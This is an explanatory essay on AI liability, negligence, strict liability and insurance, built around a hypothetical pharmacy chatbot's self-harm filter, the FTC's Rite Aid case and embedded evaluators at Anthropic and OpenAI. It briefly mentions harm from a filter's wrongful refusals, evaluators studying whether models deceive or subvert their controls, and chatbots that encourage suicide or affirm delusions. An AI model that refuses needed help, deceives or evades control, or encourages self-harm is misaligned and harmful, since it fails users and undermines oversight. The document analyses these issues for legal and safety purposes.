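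A record can accurately make an absolute claim about a simple rule on actions. For example, "The chatbot cannot order more than 28 tablets" is true if every order passes through a working check on the quantity. For the self-harm filter, the pharmacy could write: "In February 2026 the filter missed 4% of 500 test conversations written to resemble customers at risk. It does not reliably stop people who try to evade it." This gives the error rate for a specific use and discloses the weakness against deliberate evasion, and it remains true if the filter later misses a conversation.

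Publishing a guardrail's miss rate gives the plaintiff a number, and a company's lawyers may object that this amounts to a confession. But the plaintiff would probably obtain the test results anyway, and if an internal report showed a 4% miss rate, a promise of prevention would look much worse than an honest figure.

Amer and colleagues want policymakers to ask three questions of anyone who proposes an AI system or a restriction on one. The questions are part of an ethical argument and don't bind a court, but they can be used to check the wording, and they expose gaps in the pharmacy's record.

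The record should state exactly what is being assured, and separate what someone has proved from what someone has measured and what the company merely expects. The pharmacy can prove that the tablet limit holds under stated assumptions, and it has measured the 4%. If all its test conversations were in English, its belief that the filter works in Spanish is only an expectation, and the record should label it as one.

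*What harm might the restriction cause?* The specimen record lists 100 wrongly blocked conversations a day but doesn't describe them. One might be from a parent who needs an answer quickly because their child has just swallowed some tablets. Amer and colleagues argue that a company can't assume its refusals are harmless, so staff should read a sample of blocked conversations and record what the customers needed.

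The record should show who can question and repair the system. That person needs enough information, time and authority to do so, and Amer and colleagues argue that a human approval step alone is not responsible oversight. The duty pharmacist can take over a chat but can't change the threshold, so the record should name someone who can and explain how the duty pharmacist reaches them.

### The safeguards missing at Rite Aid

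The US Federal Trade Commission has published a list of the safeguards it expected from one company, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In December 2023 it filed a complaint (FTC, 2023) over the chain's past use of face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The system compared customers' faces on camera with a database of photographs. When the similarity score passed a threshold, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave.

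The software raised thousands of false alarms. Employees followed innocent customers, accused them in public and called the police. Employees also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Like the pharmacy's filter, the system had a score, a threshold and a person who acted on the flag, though it wasn't a guardrail around a chatbot.

| What Rite Aid failed to do, according to the FTC | Evidence in the complaint |
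|---|---|
| Consider the risks to customers | A presentation in favour of expanding the programme named one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance" |
| Test accuracy before using the system | Rite Aid sought no test results from either vendor and didn't measure false alarms in its pilot |
| Keep poor photographs out of the database | Employees regularly added blurry and badly lit pictures, against company policy |
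| Train and supervise employees | In nearly all cases Rite Aid had no record that employees had received the required one to two hours of training |
| Monitor accuracy afterwards | Employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020 |

The FTC also alleges that Rite Aid never checked whether the system made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Low-scoring alerts, which were more likely to be wrong, were significantly more common in shops in mainly Black or Asian areas than in mainly white ones. An overall error rate would not have shown this difference. The pharmacy's equivalent would be a filter that works well on standard English but badly on slang or a second language.

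One vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification in its contract. A company that buys a guardrail therefore can't assume that the seller has vouched for its accuracy, and needs to run its own tests.

Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Progressive Grocer reports that the company disagrees with the allegations about face recognition. The FTC was enforcing a ban on unfair business practices, not the law of negligence, but a plaintiff's expert could still cite the list to show what a careful company does. According to Security Magazine, the settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years and required it to stop using any similar technology whose risks it can't control.

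### Discovery, privilege and known gaps

Plaintiffs can usually read a company's safety records. In a federal civil suit, each side can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. That can include drafts, test logs and employees' chat messages. A company cannot withhold a document just because it is confidential, although a judge can restrict who sees trade secrets. Once a company reasonably expects a suit, it must stop deleting relevant files. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell jurors to assume the contents were unfavourable to the company.

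Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made for the purpose of legal advice. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that the privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the pharmacy can't hide a 4% miss rate by sending the test report to its lawyer.

A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects litigation. The bank Capital One tried to use this rule to withhold a report on its 2019 data breach. Its outside lawyers had engaged a security firm, Mandiant, to investigate, but in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have commissioned much the same one without any lawsuit. A filter's routine records have even less to do with expected litigation. The pharmacy also can't show jurors the favourable half of a privileged report and withhold the rest, so it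 has to be willing to disclose any record it uses in its defence.

Disclosure hurts a company most when the record shows a known gap that nobody repaired. In May 2020, Rite Aid employees in the Bronx added a photograph to a database, and by July it had produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match". The photograph stayed in the database. An executive wrote to the vendor that another picture had caused "dozens of false alerts" in a day, and the FTC quotes that message against the company.

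The plaintiff has to show that a careful company would have found a gap in its safeguards, unless the company already knew about it, which its own documents may prove. Knowing about a gap can also lead to punitive damages, which in many states require proof that the defendant consciously disregarded a danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages partly because Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness of the Pinto's fuel tank.

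Failing to look for gaps is no protection either, because the FTC's list includes failure to test. For each gap, the record should therefore give a repair date, a temporary measure and the person responsible, or the reason for leaving the gap open. The pharmacy took 13 days to change its threshold after the miss on 21 April, but pharmacists answered the dose questions in the meantime. If they hadn't, and another customer had been harmed on 30 April, the incident entry would have been the best evidence against the pharmacy.

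### Who vouches for the record?

The pharmacy wrote its own record, so jurors may wonder what it left out. An outside assessor can help show whether anything is missing, depending on what the assessor is allowed to see and publish. The largest AI companies began such arrangements in 2026.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had access similar to an employee's. One of Anthropic's stated criteria is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

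Those terms are better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

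In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details Transluce's terms, under which Transluce takes no payment and OpenAI had to approve the staff it sends. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions on what that team may publish.

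| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Eleven weeks | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Limits on publication | In the November report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on models used only inside OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo must confirm employees' statements independently or get OpenAI's formal attestation |
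| What the assessor may reveal about those limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | How redactions and refused attestations affected its conclusions |

Mowshowitz argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

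A redacted report is weak evidence in court by itself, because an expert witness has to show the data behind an opinion. But redacting the published version doesn't make the full text privileged. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a plaintiff in a relevant case could ask for them. OpenAI has to be careful about what it shows assessors, because sharing a lawyer's confidential advice with them could waive the privilege that protects it.

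These assessments would rarely help in a case like Raine. Apollo is studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Neither is measuring how often a filter misses a suicidal teenager's message. The pharmacy could hire a testing firm to measure that for its own filter. It should publish the terms, including the fee, because a plaintiff's lawyer will ask about them.

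The scope of an assessment can also shrink after the announcement. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in December that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI calls this claim a mischaracterisation. The limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may describe those limits publicly, so if OpenAI ever cites the assessment as evidence of care, a plaintiff can point to the questions Apollo could not answer.

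## Does legal credit for safeguards make systems safer?

A company can earn legal credit for a filter that works or for documents that describe one. How this credit affects safety depends on whether courts can tell the difference.

Suppose the online pharmacy's self-harm filter does well on standard test messages but misses many of the indirect ones that customers write. Its paperwork costs $20,000 a year. A better filter would cost another $200,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 million harm from 5% to 1%, the same figures as the guardrail that passed the Carroll Towing test. The table gives the pharmacy's expected yearly cost if every injured customer sues and can prove causation.

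| Rule | Paperwork and weak filter | Paperwork and better filter |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the court examines the filter | $520,000 | $220,000 |
| Negligence, and the court trusts the paperwork | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Safe harbour for listed documents | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Strict liability | $520,000 | $320,000 |

The pharmacy has a financial reason to buy the better filter only if a court will examine the filter or liability is strict. Under negligence, if the pharmacy can't predict whether the court will examine the filter properly, it should buy the better one when the chance of a proper examination is above 40%, because 40% of $500,000 is $200,000.

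### The case for giving credit

Ramakrishnan argues that legal credit for care strengthens the people inside a company who want to take more care. Under negligence, a general counsel can tell the company's leaders that better testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin. Under strict liability, the counsel can't make that argument, and businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to the risks make more of the decisions. A lawyer could still point out that fewer accidents mean fewer payouts, so the difference matters most when a single accident would bankrupt the company.

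With a safe harbour, a company knows in advance which steps will protect it and can budget for them, whereas two juries may disagree about the same threshold. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes a California proposal, SB 813, to shield developers that comply with third-party standards, even standards that no legislature has enacted. It also warns that too much emphasis on procedure could produce "accountability theatre", and that qualified independent auditors are scarce.

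The certainty comes from fixing the list of steps in advance, but a fixed list may not address weaknesses discovered later. If the list requires a yearly test on standard messages, and the pharmacy's staff discover in March that indirect messages get through, the pharmacy can do nothing and stay protected. Legislators could require companies to repair every weakness they know about, as Colorado's abandoned defence required them to cure violations. But a court would then have to decide whether each repair was good enough, which would remove much of the certainty.

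Another option is to give credit for results. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), a report on liability and insurance, suggests easing the rules for technology that is demonstrably safer. The pharmacy could earn this credit if an outsider measured a low miss rate on new messages from its own customers. That result would be harder to fake than a manual, though someone would still have to choose and label the messages.

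A complete shield would also remove the insurer's reason to check how well the filter works, because if nobody can sue the pharmacy, its liability insurer has no claims to pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) argues that insurance can encourage companies to measure risks and adopt effective safeguards, but probably won't work without liability.

### Policies that courts take on trust

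The main evidence on whether courts check that compliance measures work in practice comes from American employment law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman explains in *Working Law* (2016) how employers' own ideas of compliance can shape what judges accept as compliance. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do. Employers responded with complaint procedures, anti-harassment policies and equal opportunity offices. According to Edelman, Krieger and colleagues in *When organizations rule*, these measures became symbols of compliance within organisations before courts came to defer to them.

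*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) measured how this deference related to case outcomes. Trained law students read a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and recorded how the judge had treated each policy or procedure. A judge "deferred" by using a policy as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, either without examining whether the policy was adequate or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), for example, under the employer's policy, an employee was supposed to report harassment to her supervisor, the person she was accusing. The court acknowledged this but ruled for the employer, stating that "any reasonable policy will do".

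Each policy that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the odds that the employee would win anything by about two thirds, and each policy that a judge examined and found adequate cut them by about 70%. For an employee who would otherwise have a 43% chance, the average in the sample, one policy would reduce the chance to about 20% if the judge deferred to it and about 19% if the judge examined and approved it. An unexamined policy therefore helped the employer almost as much as an approved one, and judges deferred to nearly twice as many policies as they examined and approved.

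Some of these judges may have decided against the employee first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared opinions by the same judge, so it doesn't simply reflect some judges favouring employers. It also held when employers asked for summary judgment, where judges aren't allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour. Some employees may still have had weak cases for reasons the students didn't record. The study also didn't test whether the policies worked. Earlier research it cites found that diversity training did little for women and minorities, but that hiring and promotion targets employers had to answer for increased the number of female and minority managers.

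AI companies are in a similar position in some ways. "Reasonable care" is as vague as "discrimination", and a company's lawyers can show a judge an impressive list of safeguards. The theory may also apply beyond employment. Kimberly Krawiec, reviewing Edelman's book, wrote that the conditions it describes, such as the lack of clear outcome measures, are especially relevant to financial regulation.

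But most of the employment cases turned on an employer's motive, which nobody can observe, so judges used the policies as indirect evidence. Edelman and colleagues found more deference in those cases than in harassment cases, where the Supreme Court had made the policies themselves legally relevant. In a negligence case over a guardrail, the main issue is often how well the filter works, and an expert can check that by running it on test messages. Deference should be less common when the plaintiff has such an expert. A plaintiff without one, like Walters, may leave the company's description of its safeguards unchallenged. The study also covers judges' written opinions, so it is weak evidence about what juries would do.

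### Making companies pay whatever care they took

Under strict liability, it doesn't matter whether a court can recognise a bad filter. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already makes people pay for the harm these two activities cause, however careful they were, because the activities are uncommon and remain dangerous even when people take care. Under this rule, the pharmacy would have to pay compensation despite its paperwork. If staff found that indirect messages were getting past the filter, the pharmacy would have a reason to fix the problem whenever the repair cost less than the injuries it would prevent.

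One objection to strict liability is the cost of insurance. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many injured people already have health insurance. When a company's liability insurance covers the same injury, customers pay for both policies, partly through higher prices. Strict liability would greatly increase this duplication, so it might leave people worse off even if it made products safer. The objection is weaker for losses that victims' own insurance rarely covers, such as a family's grief.

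Strict liability also works badly when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, the safer choice might save it from liability if the jury could tell the difference between the two releases.

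According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models became more dangerous, and would use punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Courts would add these damages after a "near miss", a smaller accident that reveals the larger risk. Suppose an AI agent causes $2 million in damage, and experts estimate that failures of this kind have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm from that risk is $10 million, so the court could add that amount. If the chance is really 1 in 10 million, the right figure is only $100,000, and there is no record of past disasters to check the estimate against. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI defends such damages but accepts that calculating them is "a formidable epistemic challenge".

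Companies might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen, so he would make damages depend heavily on how closely preventing the small harm is tied to preventing the large one. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that liability is poorly suited to disasters that give no warning, and that it can't sensibly make one company pay for prompting its rivals to race.

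### What insurers exclude and what they check

Compulsory insurance depends on insurers being willing to sell it. For years, ordinary business policies covered many losses involving AI because they didn't mention it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes how this is changing. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard general liability wording most American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.

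Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use this form and two narrower ones. Not all insurers have asked. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that in September most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI and the market had no clear standard.

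If the pharmacy's insurer adopts CG 40 47, the pharmacy's general liability policy won't cover an injury caused by the chatbot. The exclusion applies to the technology regardless of how much care the pharmacy took, so improving the filter won't restore the cover. Lyons says insurers want the exclusion because one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and they have little history from which to set a price. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objects that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and told investors there had been very few claims so far (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

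There is less public evidence about which safeguards insurers require. The broker Lockton has warned that insurers may assess and price risks differently as AI agents make transactions too quickly for people to check, according to *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026). The start-up Harbor wants to monitor a company's agents, block their bad actions and insure the remaining risk, as Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports. An insurer that ran the guardrail itself and covered the losses it failed to prevent would lose money if the guardrail did not work in practice.

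Cyber insurance has a longer record. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that insurers usually assess a company's security with long questionnaires, which often fail to capture how the company has set up its safeguards. The pharmacy, for example, could truthfully answer "yes" when asked if it has a self-harm filter, and the insurer still wouldn't know how the filter was set up. Because insurers couldn't measure the risk well, they based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, and companies that invested in better security often got no discount.

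Insurers also learned less from incidents than they might have. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the information came up in a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to help companies limit their liability without making their systems much safer.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives a more hopeful account of the same history, in which insurers' fears helped make multi-factor authentication (such as a password plus a code sent to a phone) standard practice. Both accounts can be true, because checking that a company uses a safeguard is easier than checking that the safeguard works. An employee of an AI insurance start-up, replying to Schwarcz and Wolff in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether insurers will spread good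 practice or outside checks will become "box-ticking exercises".

### Treating a malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan would keep the negligence standard but make negligence easier to prove in the worst cases. If a model clearly malfunctions, the plaintiff could reach the jury without expert testimony or other evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then find for the plaintiff but wouldn't have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused the injury.

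Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first is that the model behaves much like a person and does something harmful that would be a serious legal wrong, such as a crime, if a person did it. The second is that the model violates a clear expectation of safety held by its user or others. Both would cover a chatbot whose encouragement drives a user to suicide, or one that confirms a psychotic user's belief that a relative is plotting murder, leading the user to kill. Courts already allow a similar inference in other negligence cases when an accident is of a kind that usually results from carelessness, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

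The proposal would help plaintiffs who can't find an expert to challenge a company's account of its safeguards. Many independent testers of AI models used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to the models. Under the proposal, a company with impressive documentation but a weak filter could face a jury even if no expert was willing to testify against it.

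A malfunction doesn't prove carelessness, though. If a chatbot has a billion conversations and one in 100 million goes terribly wrong, ten will go terribly wrong, and each jury will see only one. Ramakrishnan calls a clear malfunction "powerful (if not conclusive)" evidence of negligence, and the developer can offer its test results in response. In this respect the proposal is milder than Rhode Island bill S0358, as described by AI Frontiers. That bill would also compare the AI's conduct with a person's, but it could make even a developer that took considerable care pay for injuries to non-users.

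Another drawback is that plaintiffs who can rely on the malfunction have less reason to seek a company's internal records, and records uncovered in lawsuits over cars have led to safety recalls. Ramakrishnan accepts this drawback, partly because plaintiffs who want punitive damages will still look for evidence of serious wrongdoing.

The doctrine might not cover many ordinary filter failures. If the pharmacy's chatbot urges a customer to take an overdose, it has plainly malfunctioned. But suppose the filter misses an indirect hint and the chatbot correctly states the maximum dose of a medicine. A pharmacist who missed the same hint wouldn't have committed a crime, and it isn't clear that customers expect a chatbot to catch it. The customer would probably have to prove negligence in the ordinary way, with evidence about the filter.

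### The incentive not to look

Suppose an employee suggests checking 5,000 conversations that the filter didn't flag. If the check reveals a serious weakness, the pharmacy will have to pay for a repair, and a plaintiff will have a document showing that the pharmacy knew about the weakness. If nobody checks, no such document exists. Ramakrishnan argues that every form of liability somewhat discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. This is especially worrying for advanced AI, because most of the expertise is inside the companies, and society relies on them to discover the dangers.

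The usual reply is that failing to look can itself be negligent. If other companies sample unflagged conversations and the pharmacy never has, a jury may decide that it should have. This argument is strongest when the harm can be traced to a conversation. After a suicide, a family may find the conversation on a phone, and their lawyer can ask why nobody at the pharmacy had noticed similar ones. But the plaintiff must also show that a check would probably have found the weakness in time, which is difficult if the pharmacy kept no conversations to examine.

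If a criminal uses a downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victims may never learn which model it was, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log its use. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to release models for download, which is riskier. In a negligence case, a jury could find that choice careless, which offsets the incentive. Strict liability has no such offset, because the developer is liable however careful it was.

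Strict liability may give companies more reason to look for weaknesses that could cause harm victims can trace. The pharmacy would have to compensate an injured customer whether or not it knew about the weakness, so finding it early would mainly save money. The pharmacy could still face punitive damages if it knew about the weakness and did nothing. The malfunction doctrine would also make ignorance less useful in the cases it covers, since the plaintiff wouldn't need an internal memo to reach the jury, and a company that had never looked for weaknesses would have little evidence to offer in its defence.

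Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could increase the penalties for ignorance of risks. A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm, or had not employed competent, independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not employing such investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check that developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

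Schwarcz and Wolff also favour rules that apply before a lawsuit, particularly compulsory reporting, because insurers and regulators need data on which safeguards work. They praise California's SB 53 for this reason, although the law doesn't apply to a company as small as the pharmacy.
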